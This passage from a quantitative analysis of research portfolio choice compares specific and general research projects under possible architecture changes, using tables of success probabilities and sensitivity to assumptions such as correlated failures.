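| Second | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| Third | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| Fourth | 0.043 | 0.061 |

The first three projects should be specific and the rest general. After three specific projects, specific research will probably succeed if the architecture stays the same, and another specific project would not help if the architecture changes. With ten projects, three specific and seven general have a 71 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 50 per cent for ten specific and 65 per cent for ten general.

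The point at which general work becomes the better choice depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Changed assumption | First project that should be general |
|---|---|
| None | Fourth |
| The chance of a major change is 20 per cent | Sixth |
| Specific projects still succeed with probability 0.05 after a change | Fifth |
| Specific projects still succeed with probability 0.1 after a change | None |
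| General projects succeed with probability 0.05 | Fifth |
| General projects succeed with probability 0.01 | Ninth |
| Specific projects all rely on one assumption that may be false | Second |

If a specific project keeps even a quarter of its original chance of success after the architecture changes, it does as well as a general project in that case and better if the architecture stays the same, so the funder has no reason to choose general work. This can happen even if the findings don't transfer, because researchers might redo the work on the new architecture in time, which is roughly what Nanda's team is counting on.

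Correlated failures, by contrast, favour general projects. In the last row, all the specific projects depend on an assumption with a 50 per cent chance of being true, such as that models' written reasoning is honest. If the assumption is true and the architecture doesn't change, each project has a 0.8 chance of success. If it is false, they all fail. A single project still has a 0.4 chance of success without a change of architecture, but a second one adds only 0.04, compared with 0.08 for a general project.

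General projects can fail together too. Suppose they all rely on one mathematical idea that has a 20 per cent chance of being right and, if the idea is right, each project succeeds half the time. The fourth project should still be general, but the fifth should be specific again, because a second general project based on the same idea adds only 0.030, compared with 0.039 for another specific project. A funder who wants more general projects would do better to choose ones that rely on different ideas.
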